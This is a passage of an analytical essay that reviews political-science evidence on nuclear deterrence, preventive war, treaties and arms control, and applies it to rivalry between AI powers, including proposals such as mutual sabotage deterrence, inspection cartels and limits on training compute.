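A state that fears attack has more reason to build nuclear weapons, so prior hostility is a confounder. A comparison by Bailo and Goldsmith shows how badly it can mislead. They score the conflict between each pair of states in each year by combining the level of hostility with the number of deaths, and a year without a dispute scores zero.

| Pairs of states, 1954–2010 | Pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
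|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has nuclear weapons | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One has nuclear weapons | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both have nuclear weapons | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

Nuclear pairs of countries have 25 times as much conflict on average as non-nuclear pairs, but the comparison is misleading because most non-nuclear pairs, like Tanzania and Turkey, have little to fight about. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no conflict, and five account for more than four-fifths of the group's total. India and Pakistan have the highest average, and they were enemies for decades before either had nuclear weapons.

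Gartzke and Jo (2009), in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, tried to remove this bias with an instrumental variable, as Chiba and Gartzke later did when they used birth rates to study democracy. They looked for variation in states' decisions to seek nuclear weapons that did not come from existing tensions. After this correction, nuclear weapons raised a state's diplomatic status but had little effect on whether it fought. This result, like the one based on birth rates, depends on how valid the instrument is.

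Other research does find some deterrence. In *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and allowed for two possible selection effects. They found that opponents of nuclear states were more restrained about turning to violence, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. These findings are compatible because a weapon can limit how far a quarrel goes without preventing it. Gartzke and Jo's measure of whether states fight may miss that kind of restraint.

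Bailo and Goldsmith studied three rivalries more closely by constructing an artificial comparison for each. For India and Pakistan, they combined other pairs of states, weighted to match the two countries' pattern of conflict as closely as possible before 1990, the year to which Bailo and Goldsmith date Pakistan's bomb. The mixture's level of conflict after 1990 is an estimate of what would have happened if India and Pakistan had not both become nuclear powers. The two countries had more conflict than the mixture did, as the stability-instability paradox predicts. China and India had less than their comparison after 1988, and North Korea and the United States had no more than theirs after 2006. The method reduces the problem of irrelevant comparisons, but it cannot rule out the effects of other changes at about the same time, such as the insurgency that had already begun in Kashmir by 1990.

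Even close study of a single war can leave the effect of nuclear weapons uncertain. During the Kargil fighting, India kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control in Kashmir. Paul Kapur cites the Indian army chief's explanation that political leaders wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly doubts that world opinion could have restrained a government facing an angry public and an election, and credits Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence is not enough to decide between these explanations. Sood (2026) lists five further crises between the two countries, in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025, none of which became a full-scale war, and has no doubt that deterrence played a part. These crises are some evidence that deterrence works, but world opinion and outside diplomacy could also have helped to contain each of them.

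Nuclear deterrence explains peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, or between the United States and China, better than joint democracy does. It explains peace between Britain and France poorly, and it cannot directly explain why democracies without nuclear weapons have not fought each other, though some of them rely on American protection. The two theories mostly account for different pairs of states, and deterrence is much more relevant to the two leading AI powers.

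### Could AI make a nuclear power defenceless?

Fearon argues that AGI will not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To do so, it would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

A first strike has to succeed against every target. If an attacker must destroy 200 nuclear weapons and has a 99 per cent chance against each, its chance of destroying them all is only about 13 per cent (0.99 to the power of 200). On average, two would survive. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need a chance of about 99.95 per cent against each. Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack realistically, so even a very intelligent system would have no good way to estimate its chance of success.

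The defender can also respond by building decoys, keeping bombers in the air, or choosing at random where to send its mobile launchers, which no amount of intelligence will predict. Missile defence would face similar difficulties, because a rival could add missiles or deliver its weapons another way. Russian worries about American missile defences appear to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. A state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance.

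My calculation of the odds would be too optimistic for the defender if one failure could disable many weapons together.

An intrusion might disable the command network. Fearon proposes disconnecting such systems from outside networks and authenticating orders with random codes printed on paper. An attacker that did disable the network would probably do so only temporarily, and would still have to destroy the weapons before the network recovered. Fearon accepts that AI could make present-day forces more vulnerable until their owners adapt, and that the resulting arms race would bring its own dangers. He worries more about small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

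These arguments reassure a government only if it believes them. Mueller holds that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quicker to attack in a crisis. They add that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already penetrated its systems, so that both sides expected to win.

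Fearon and Mueller disagree less than they seem to. Fearon also thinks that mutual fear during a crisis is more dangerous than a planned first strike, and Mueller expects deterrence to keep working in most cases, because leaders seldom take risks they recognise as large. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate the military value of AGI, but notes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate it.

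### Is speed or ambiguity the greater danger?

Brundage fears the race itself. Kreps fears the ambiguity before AGI arrives, and she draws on the early Cold War, when the two superpowers knew little about each other and went through repeated crises between 1945 and 1962. She hopes that AGI could eventually help by forecasting how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions. Her argument assumes that governments can see roughly how capable each other's systems are, for example from published test results or the amount of computing power in use.

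This assumption matters more to her case than speed does. If the race were fast and secret, governments would have to guess, and they would have less time to correct their guesses. Brundage gives reasons to expect competition to weaken caution too. AI companies once held back new models for months, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies under which they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

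Kreps and Brundage also started from different forecasts. In 2025 Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast. If the ambiguous period will be short anyway, shortening it further would achieve little.

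Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than leaders can understand what is happening. Mueller thinks the historical evidence against accidental wars is strong. Brundage would reply that leaders in past crises always had some time to think, which automation could take away. The historical record cannot settle this because none of those crises involved such systems. Experiments with AI models in simulated crises offer some indirect evidence.

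### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers could deter one another from racing for control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. As Mazarr describes it, if one state seemed close to an AI monopoly, its rivals would sabotage the project, first perhaps by secretly corrupting a model's training and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. Knowing this, no state would try to gain a monopoly. In the preventive-war model, the threat would keep the peace by preventing the shift in power.

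Mazarr raises several objections. Neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI facilities on the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat of a decisive attack isn't credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and no obvious threshold separates permitted research from a bid for dominance. A state might also hope to finish before anyone attacked, and then use its new systems to protect itself. Each government would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough and might strike because of a mistake.

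Mueller also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. The Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas this proposal depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Retaliating in kind may not deter sabotage either, because a state that is losing the AI race might gladly, in his chess terms, trade its rook for its opponent's queen.

Defenders of the proposal could answer that it partly describes what frightened governments would do anyway, and that covert sabotage requires far less than destroying every data centre. The second point fairly answers the objection about hundreds of targets, but relying on covert sabotage makes the threshold problem worse. A threat deters only if the other side knows what will trigger it, and secret sabotage in response to an unclear offence may look like ordinary aggression.

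Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent. Sobek, Foster and Robison found that the closer a state came to acquiring nuclear weapons, the greater its risk of being attacked. The risk fell sharply once it had them, though not below the level for states that never sought them. Prior hostility could explain part of the rise, since endangered states are the ones that seek the bomb. The sharp fall afterwards is harder to explain that way, but the theory of preventive war predicts it. However, a nuclear programme depends on a limited number of specialised sites, and a large AI industry would be much harder for an attacker to set back.

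In a 2025 article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues judged a major war over AI to be possible but unlikely. Mueller also observes, citing a separate study of preventive attack by Burdette and Demelash, that a state that already had AGI might attack to preserve its advantage. These are expert judgements, not frequencies calculated from past cases, because no government has yet faced this choice.

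### Restraint and resilience instead

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Since neither would trust a promise alone, he combines it with better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience. Each country would disperse and protect its data centres, strengthen its computer security, and prepare essential services to keep running during an attack. Frelinger and Mueller also want the United States to strengthen its AI industry against attack and to develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy doesn't slow AI development or depend on winning the race.

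Resilience has a practical advantage over a promise because a government can build it without trusting anyone. But spare data centres and tighter security are expensive, and private companies may resist paying for them. Resilience also conflicts with reassurance, because a country whose AI industry is safe from attack has less to fear from breaking its promises, and its rivals lose one means of holding it to them.

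Mazarr's case depends on AI advancing through many small steps and reaching different fields at different times. Governments would then see dangers coming and could adapt. Progress is already clearly uneven, but a particular military capability can change abruptly even if AI as a whole improves gradually.

### Attack and defence on computer networks

Hacking may be such a skill. In 2025 Brundage expected AI to transform computer security by the end of the year, and cited RAND research finding that leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers. AI systems can already break into real networks, as OpenAI's agents did with an Australian government data portal, but that intrusion doesn't show how well they would do against a prepared defender.

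Laboratory tests can mislead in the same way. Researchers who let a model attack an undefended simulated network measure only one side of the offence-defence balance. Defenders in a real organisation might notice the intruder, cut off its access or deceive it. They could also run the same model on their own network beforehand and fix the flaws it found. Unless the test includes defenders with similar tools, a successful break-in can show that attack has become easier, but not that it has gained on defence.

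An attacker planning a nuclear first strike must find every enemy weapon, while a hacker attacking a network may need only one weakness that the defender has missed. Defenders know their own systems and can search them first, but this helps only if they fix what they find promptly.

Better AI should help defenders as well as attackers. Fearon expects that if AI gets much better at attacking networks, it will improve about as much at finding and disabling intrusions, so the net effect is unclear if both sides have comparable systems.

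Fearon suggests that equal hacking ability could make war between states slightly less likely. A general who cannot rule out enemy tampering with the army's systems has less confidence in any complex operation. If only one side could disable its enemy's communications and find every intrusion into its own, conventional attack could become much more attractive to that side, at least for a time. Neither case amounts to destroying a nuclear arsenal, and disabling an isolated nuclear command system is much harder than breaking into a company's network.

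Smaller attacks are a more immediate problem because retaliation requires knowing whom to punish. Brundage expects models capable of crippling cyberattacks to become widely accessible well before effective global safeguards exist. A state that sabotaged a rival's data centre could then more plausibly blame somebody else. If an attacker expects to gain 20 from an attack and to lose 100 if punished, cutting the chance of identification from 50 to 10 per cent would make the attack worthwhile, even if the victim always retaliated when it identified the attacker.

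### When technology helps or hinders agreements

Technology also affects whether an agreement can sustain itself. Fearon points out that with some weapons, each state prefers to deploy defensively if its rival does, and offensively if its rival does. It is then stable for both states to deploy defensively, but also for both to deploy offensively.

| The state's own deployment | Rival deploys defensively | Rival deploys offensively |
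|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 3 | 0 |
| Offensive | 2 | 1 |

Two states that expect the worst of each other will both deploy offensively and get a payoff of 1 each. An agreement could raise this to 3 each, and neither would gain by breaking it, because being the only state with an offensive deployment is worth 2. The agreement needs only enough openness for each state to see what the other has done, not a court or police force. But if a new technology raised the value of being the only state with an offensive deployment to 4, each would want to cheat, and the agreement would fail without penalties or a way to stop violations in time.

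AI could make peace easier or harder to keep. Rendall and colleagues note that it might help governments monitor arms control agreements, and better tools for tracing cyberattacks would make threats of punishment more believable. But, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue, civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart, which makes violations easier to hide. Faster weapons would also leave less time to use a hotline or consult an ally before responding.

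Secure nuclear forces make imperfect agreements easier to accept. A state that could still retaliate after its rival cheated can tolerate inspections that miss some violations. If cheating might leave it defenceless, it would need to be nearly certain that its rival was complying, and software inspections are unlikely to provide that certainty. Protecting submarines, mobile launchers and command systems from AI-enabled attack could therefore help an AI agreement as much as better inspections would.

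## Whether treaties and international norms restrain the states that accept them

States keep most of the treaties they sign, but this is weak evidence that treaties restrain them, because a government may be renouncing a weapon it never wanted. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument in 1996 against scholars who had taken high rates of compliance as good news for international law. If a state with 100 missiles already plans to scrap 30 because they are obsolete, it can comply with a treaty limit of 70 without changing its plans.

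Downs, Rocke and Barsoom call an agreement deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. They argue that deep agreements give states more reason to cheat and so need stronger enforcement. If they are right, a long record of states keeping shallow agreements is weak evidence that they would keep deep ones.

### A treaty whose effect researchers could measure

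The best-known attempt to separate a treaty's effect from the motives for signing it concerns foreign exchange. States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty promise to let residents get foreign currency to pay for imports and other everyday transactions. Researchers can check each year whether a government has kept this promise, which they can rarely do with promises about weapons.

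The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26 per cent. Countries that had not accepted it did so in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76 per cent. In 2000 Beth Simmons controlled for measurable economic differences between the two groups and found that accepting the article made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

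*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) reanalysed the data to see what countries did before they signed. Starting about four years before signature, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. With economic conditions held constant, countries in those four years already behaved like signatories. This is largely because the IMF usually encouraged countries to sign only after they had lifted most of their restrictions. Signatories could therefore have fewer restrictions than other countries even if signing had no effect on their behaviour.

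Some motives for signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets, are hard to measure. Von Stein therefore modelled the decision to sign together with the later decision to restrict payments, and allowed the unmeasured influences on the two decisions to be correlated. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53, so the unmeasured factors that led countries to sign also made them less likely to impose restrictions. After this correction, the treaty reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and had almost no effect after that.

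Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen out unwilling states and still constrain the ones that join. They also argued that a government might lift its restrictions early because it plans to sign, so the treaty would be partly responsible for the change before signature. Von Stein had anticipated this second argument, noting that restrictions were rarest in the year of signature and became more common afterwards, which is odd for a government trying to build a reputation for compliance.

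Simmons and Hopkins had a stronger statistical objection. When they reran von Stein's model assuming that hidden motives played no part, the estimate rose only from 13 points to about 16. Most of the fall from 27 therefore came from other choices, especially how the model handled the time since a country last had restrictions. With von Stein's treatment of time, Simmons's original model would have given about 12 points without correcting for hidden motives.

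They then paired signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signings.

| Analysis | Reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Raw difference between the groups | 50 points |
| Simmons, with economic controls | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein, correcting for hidden motives | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
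| Simmons and Hopkins, with matched countries | 24 points in the year after signing |

The margin of error on the last figure runs from about 4 to 43 points, which includes both 13 and 27. Matching also corrects only for differences that researchers have measured. Simmons and Hopkins included three signs of a government's commitment to open markets, but a country could resemble its match on all three and still have had private reasons for signing. The treaty probably had some effect, at least for a short time, and roughly half or more of the raw difference had other causes.

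Von Stein still sees a use for treaties that mostly screen. If joining is demanding enough to put off governments that don't intend to comply, membership helps others identify the ones that do. This may work less well for weapons. In Patell and Guest's model, a state that plans to dominate its rivals will accept any burden that an honest state would. Screening was also easier for the IMF because it could see whether a country had already lifted its restrictions.

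### Nuclear weapons and the laws of war

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states may keep nuclear weapons while all other members renounce them and accept inspections. Whether a state wanted nuclear weapons clearly affected whether it joined and stayed. India, Israel and Pakistan wanted them and never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for differences between the states that joined and those that did not, and found that members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is some of the best statistical evidence that an arms control treaty changes behaviour, although, as in the IMF dispute, the result depends on how well the correction captures motives that nobody can observe directly.

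A treaty is most likely to matter when a state's aims change after it has signed. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give Iran as an example. Iran had already accepted inspections when it began to seek the means to build a nuclear weapon, and those inspections made its work much harder to hide. Selection cannot explain this effect, because Iran was still bound by its commitment after its intentions had changed.

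But the treaty can limit the spread of nuclear weapons without preventing war. Iran was still a member when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspections can reassure rivals only if the rivals trust the results and believe the inspected state will not expel the inspectors later. The members also disagree about the treaty's future. Their 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

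Other treaties are meant to limit what armies do once a war has begun. James Morrow studied wars between states in the twentieth century and scored how well each side followed the rules on matters such as prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons. Each side's conduct tended to match its opponent's, and the match was closer when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified a treaty also behaved better than those that hadn't, while autocracies behaved about the same either way. Compliance was especially poor on the treatment of civilians, where individual soldiers can break the rules without orders and the victims often can't retaliate.

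Morrow's explanation is reciprocity, meaning that an army treats prisoners well partly so that its own captured soldiers will be treated well. Ratification helps because both sides then know in advance what counts as a violation. States that ratify may also be more restrained to begin with, but this would not easily explain why their conduct in war depends so much on the enemy's.

Reciprocity requires each side to recognise a deliberate violation, and autonomous weapons could make this harder. If a drone that selects its own targets hits a hospital, the victims may not know whether someone ordered the strike, the software failed or the sensors were deceived. They might retaliate for an accident, or let a crime pass because they took it for an accident. The existing laws of war already apply to such weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains,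 so commanders must still distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that commanders can reliably do this with weapons whose effects they cannot predict.

### Conquest, shared organisations and the nuclear taboo

Many scholars have credited a norm against conquest with the decline in territorial wars after 1945. In 2020, Dan Altman published a study using more complete data on attempts to seize territory. It found that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained much more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, states often began a war and then occupied large areas. Afterwards, they more often seized a small area quickly, frequently one with few people and no garrison, and hoped that the victim would not fight for it. Some of these seizures led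 to war anyway.

The norm against conquest may have led states to seize smaller territories without making them any less ambitious. Nuclear weapons, American alliances and the falling economic value of land could explain the same change. If a rule against AI-enabled attacks worked the same way, states might turn to intrusions and drone incidents too minor to justify retaliation, and some of those would escalate.

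The evidence that international organisations reduce conflict has also become more qualified over time. In 1998 Bruce Russett, John Oneal and David Davis found that pairs of states that belonged to more of the same organisations had fewer militarized disputes. Friendly states join the same organisations, so this could easily be a selection effect. Charles Boehmer, Erik Gartzke and Timothy Nordstrom reported in 2004 that organisations with strong institutions and a role in security did most to reduce conflict. Two years later Jon Pevehouse and Russett traced the reduction to organisations made up mainly of democracies. The United States and China belong to many of the same organisations, but few of either kind.

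The strongest historical evidence that a norm can restrain states is that none has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this, because the United States did not use them against North Vietnam or Iraq, which had none. Nina Tannenwald used government records and memoirs to argue that American officials gradually developed a "nuclear taboo", coming to see the weapons as unacceptable even where using them might have brought a military advantage.

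Each case has other explanations. Nuclear weapons had few suitable targets in Vietnam, and the United States had to consider how the Soviet Union and China would react. T. V. Paul calls non-use a tradition rather than a taboo, and argues that leaders respect it because breaking it would damage their country's reputation and set a dangerous precedent. Tannenwald's evidence is most persuasive on change over time. In the early 1950s, senior members of the Eisenhower administration wanted to treat nuclear weapons like any others, and later officials found that position much harder to defend. Survey experiments suggest the public's aversion to nuclear use is weaker than the word "taboo" implies.

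Even if the nuclear taboo is real, military AI lacks the conditions that helped to create it. Everyone can tell whether a nuclear weapon has exploded, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what one does to a city. AI entered warfare gradually, through software that sorts images and recommends targets, and several armies already rely on it.

### Agreements on military AI

No treaty deals specifically with military AI. States have instead produced declarations, resolutions and plans for further talks.

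| Agreement or proposal | Major absences | Legally binding? | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | China, Russia | No | None |
| Summit declaration on responsible military AI (February 2026) | United States, China | No | None |
| UN committee resolution on autonomous weapons (October 2026) | 30 of 193 UN members did not vote for it | No | None |
| Mandate to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons (November 2026) | Agreed by all parties present | Undecided | Undecided |
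| US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | All other nuclear states | No | None |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | United States, China, Google, Meta | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet negotiated | Undecided | Proposed independent checks |

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. They agreed to test military AI, review its legality and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Careful armed forces would do most of this anyway, so the declaration is shallow in the sense used by Downs and his colleagues. It may still help militaries that have not yet written their own rules.

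The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). The United States and China both supported the general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the more detailed document from Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, and the United States and China did not. Support fell as the texts became more specific, which the argument about depth predicts, but American policy towards international agreements had also changed under Donald Trump.

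Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to want to give that decision to a machine, so they probably gave up little by agreeing. Neither could check that the other was keeping the promise without examining its nuclear command system, which is one of a state's most closely guarded secrets. A government could also follow the statement's wording while a president with six minutes to decide just approved what an AI system recommended. The broader understanding on military decisions that Scott Bessent described in November 2026 has the same weaknesses.

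Two newer initiatives cover AI in general. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Such alerts could help if an AI agent broke into a foreign network by accident, since its developer could explain what had happened. But they are most useful between governments that distrust each other, and the two governments with the most reason to use them did not sign.

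Britain hopes to include the states missing from Paris through the G20, whose members include the United States, China and Russia. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that it would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. The agreement would need those states' consent, which is likely to weaken its terms.

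### The talks on autonomous weapons

Negotiators have come closest to writing law on lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The following month, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

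The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in November was supposed to build on this. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to negotiate informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats, while France wanted a document with both binding and voluntary parts. Countries that favoured a treaty softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

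Countries agreed to extend UN talks on autonomous weapons, giving government experts until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible. Brazil was one of seven countries that had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, and its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

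Any party to the convention can block a decision, so it can adopt only texts that ask little of the main military powers. One way to make a ban less demanding is to define the banned weapon narrowly. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defined them as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, that kill indiscriminately and that can evolve beyond human expectations. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so nearly every state could sign the ban without changing its plans.

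Supporters of a stronger treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as campaigners and sympathetic governments did with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s after talks under the same convention had disappointed them. More than 160 states joined the resulting ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The ban's supporters argue that it stigmatised landmines even among states that stayed out, and the United States used them very little for many years afterwards.

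The landmine ban also shows that members may leave a treaty when their circumstances change. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all of which border Russia or its ally Belarus, gave notice that they would leave. They had joined when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely, and they legally withdrew once it seemed possible. Von Stein similarly concluded that the IMF treaty does little to constrain a state once the conditions that led it to sign have gone. Members of a ban on autonomous weapons would be under the most pressure to leave just before a war, when the ban was most needed.

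Compliance would be hard to check even with willing members. An inspector who examined a Saker Scout drone on the ground could not tell whether its owner would use its ability to strike without a radio link, and a software update could add or remove that ability overnight.

### Why military AI is hard to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology determine whether states can control it by treaty: how easily inspectors can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it has spread through a country's economy and armed forces. The second determines how much an inspection would reveal. Civilian and military uses of AI look alike and both are widespread, which puts AI in what they call the dead zone for arms control.

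| | Inspection reveals few other secrets | Inspection reveals many other secrets |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Little difficulty | Inspectors need only a brief look |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Close inspection is tolerable, as with nuclear power | Dead zone, as with AI |

Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, because AI inspections could reveal more about a country's military. Uranium enrichment can serve a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to look closely, but they can do so inside a few specialised plants without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft. To establish that a general-purpose AI model had no forbidden military use, inspectors might need its code, its training data and details of how the armed forces used it, all of which a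 rival could exploit.

AI could also put other weapons in the dead zone. A warship is easy to recognise partly because it carries a crew, but a cargo ship steered by AI and carrying hidden missiles might look like any other cargo ship. Vaynman and Volpe expect that armies will be able to convert some civilian systems to military use in hours instead of months.

They don't think this is inevitable, because governments can choose to make military equipment recognisable. Early long-range missiles and space rockets looked much the same and stood on similar launch sites. By the 1970s the superpowers had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while space agencies kept using large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. This made missiles much easier to identify and count, although arms control wasn't the reason for it.

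### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading AI states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members would build verifiable digital marks into military systems, run the systems on separate hardware and networks, and make the systems' decisions easier for people to inspect. Regular audits would check for these features. Members would refuse to supply advanced military AI to countries that did not adopt the same standards.

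The model for AI rules is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for exporting nuclear technology. India could not buy sensitive technology from them until they granted it an exemption in 2008. Vaynman and Volpe think one dominant country could not impose such rules on AI, because restrictions on chip exports have not stopped Chinese companies from building competitive models. They also doubt that the United States and China could impose them without help, since other states and private companies matter.

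Companies might join for commercial reasons. Timber certified by the Forest Stewardship Council sells at higher prices, and some large retailers stock only certified timber. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because companies could have lost $600 million a year if shut out of regulated markets. Governments can also fund enforcement that companies could not provide themselves, such as the customs checks in the Kimberley Process against trade in conflict diamonds. Armed forces are large customers, so requiring them to use marked systems could give companies a similar reason to join.

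However, a mark identifies only the systems whose owners choose to apply it. A state that wanted a secret weapon would leave it unmarked and call it civilian. To catch it, inspectors would have to examine unmarked civilian systems, which would return them to the dead zone. Separate chips and networks would be more useful, because a cheat would have to mislabel its software and also avoid building visible facilities. But a state could still run military software in a commercial data centre.

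The proposal also conflicts with how governments now buy AI. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal offers versions of models that companies developed for the general public. Armed forces adopt such models because building separate ones would be slower and more expensive. Clear labels might also help an enemy find and attack military systems, which gives each state a reason to want its rivals' systems labelled and its own disguised.

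Vaynman and Volpe argued that their cartel would be possible only if nobody could gain a large advantage by cheating or keep a secret lead for long, and if the rules did not expose companies' valuable secrets. They assumed that major advances would remain fairly public and that rivals would reach them at about the same time. A country that expected AI to give it a decisive lead would have little reason to accept the rules. The cartel might therefore help with ordinary competition in drones and missiles, where Fearon's example of two defensive deployments shows how visibility can sustain restraint. But it might fail in a race for a decisive lead, the contest most likely to provoke a preventive war.

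### Counting chips instead of weapons

Inspectors could instead monitor the computing power that developers need to train advanced AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an agreement under which states would ban training above a set amount of computation, gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track all new chips. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and a few factories make almost all advanced chips. An inspector who counts chips or confirms that they are switched off learns less about a country's secrets than one who reads its code, so monitoring chips avoids part of the dead-zone problem. Governments might still refuse to open military data centres.

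The limit would have to fall as training became more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability shrinks by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slower rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 after three years. At the faster rate, it would need less than one. Barnett therefore also proposes restricting research, which would be harder to monitor than chips.

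Such an agreement would also have to come before dangerous models exist. A trained model can run on a few chips, and its files are small enough to copy easily, so a state could never prove that it had deleted every copy. Limits on training could slow the shifts in power that make preventive war attractive, but they would do little about models that armies already have.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war as low under an internationally monitored halt and high if states instead deter each other by threatening sabotage. These ratings are the judgements of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, and the low rating depends on states complying. Barnett accepts that members might have to threaten force against countries that refused. If one of those countries had nuclear weapons, enforcing the agreement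 could cause the kind of war it was meant to prevent.

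## What developers' rules on military use have done so far

A developer could limit how a government fights by refusing to supply its armed forces. A conflict between states could also involve the developer, because a rival state might sabotage its data centres or regard it as part of the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers linked AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, to American state power, although a private company, Google DeepMind, had built it.

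Some developers openly take sides. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that democracies should use AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries". He added that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to keep Claude from firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Beijing is unlikely to see such a company as neutral, whatever limits it places on its own government's use of its AI.

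Developers' earliest norms would have kept them out of most military work. As demand from armed forces grew, developers narrowed or dropped those norms.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google first faced the issue of military use over Project Maven, which at the time used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract.

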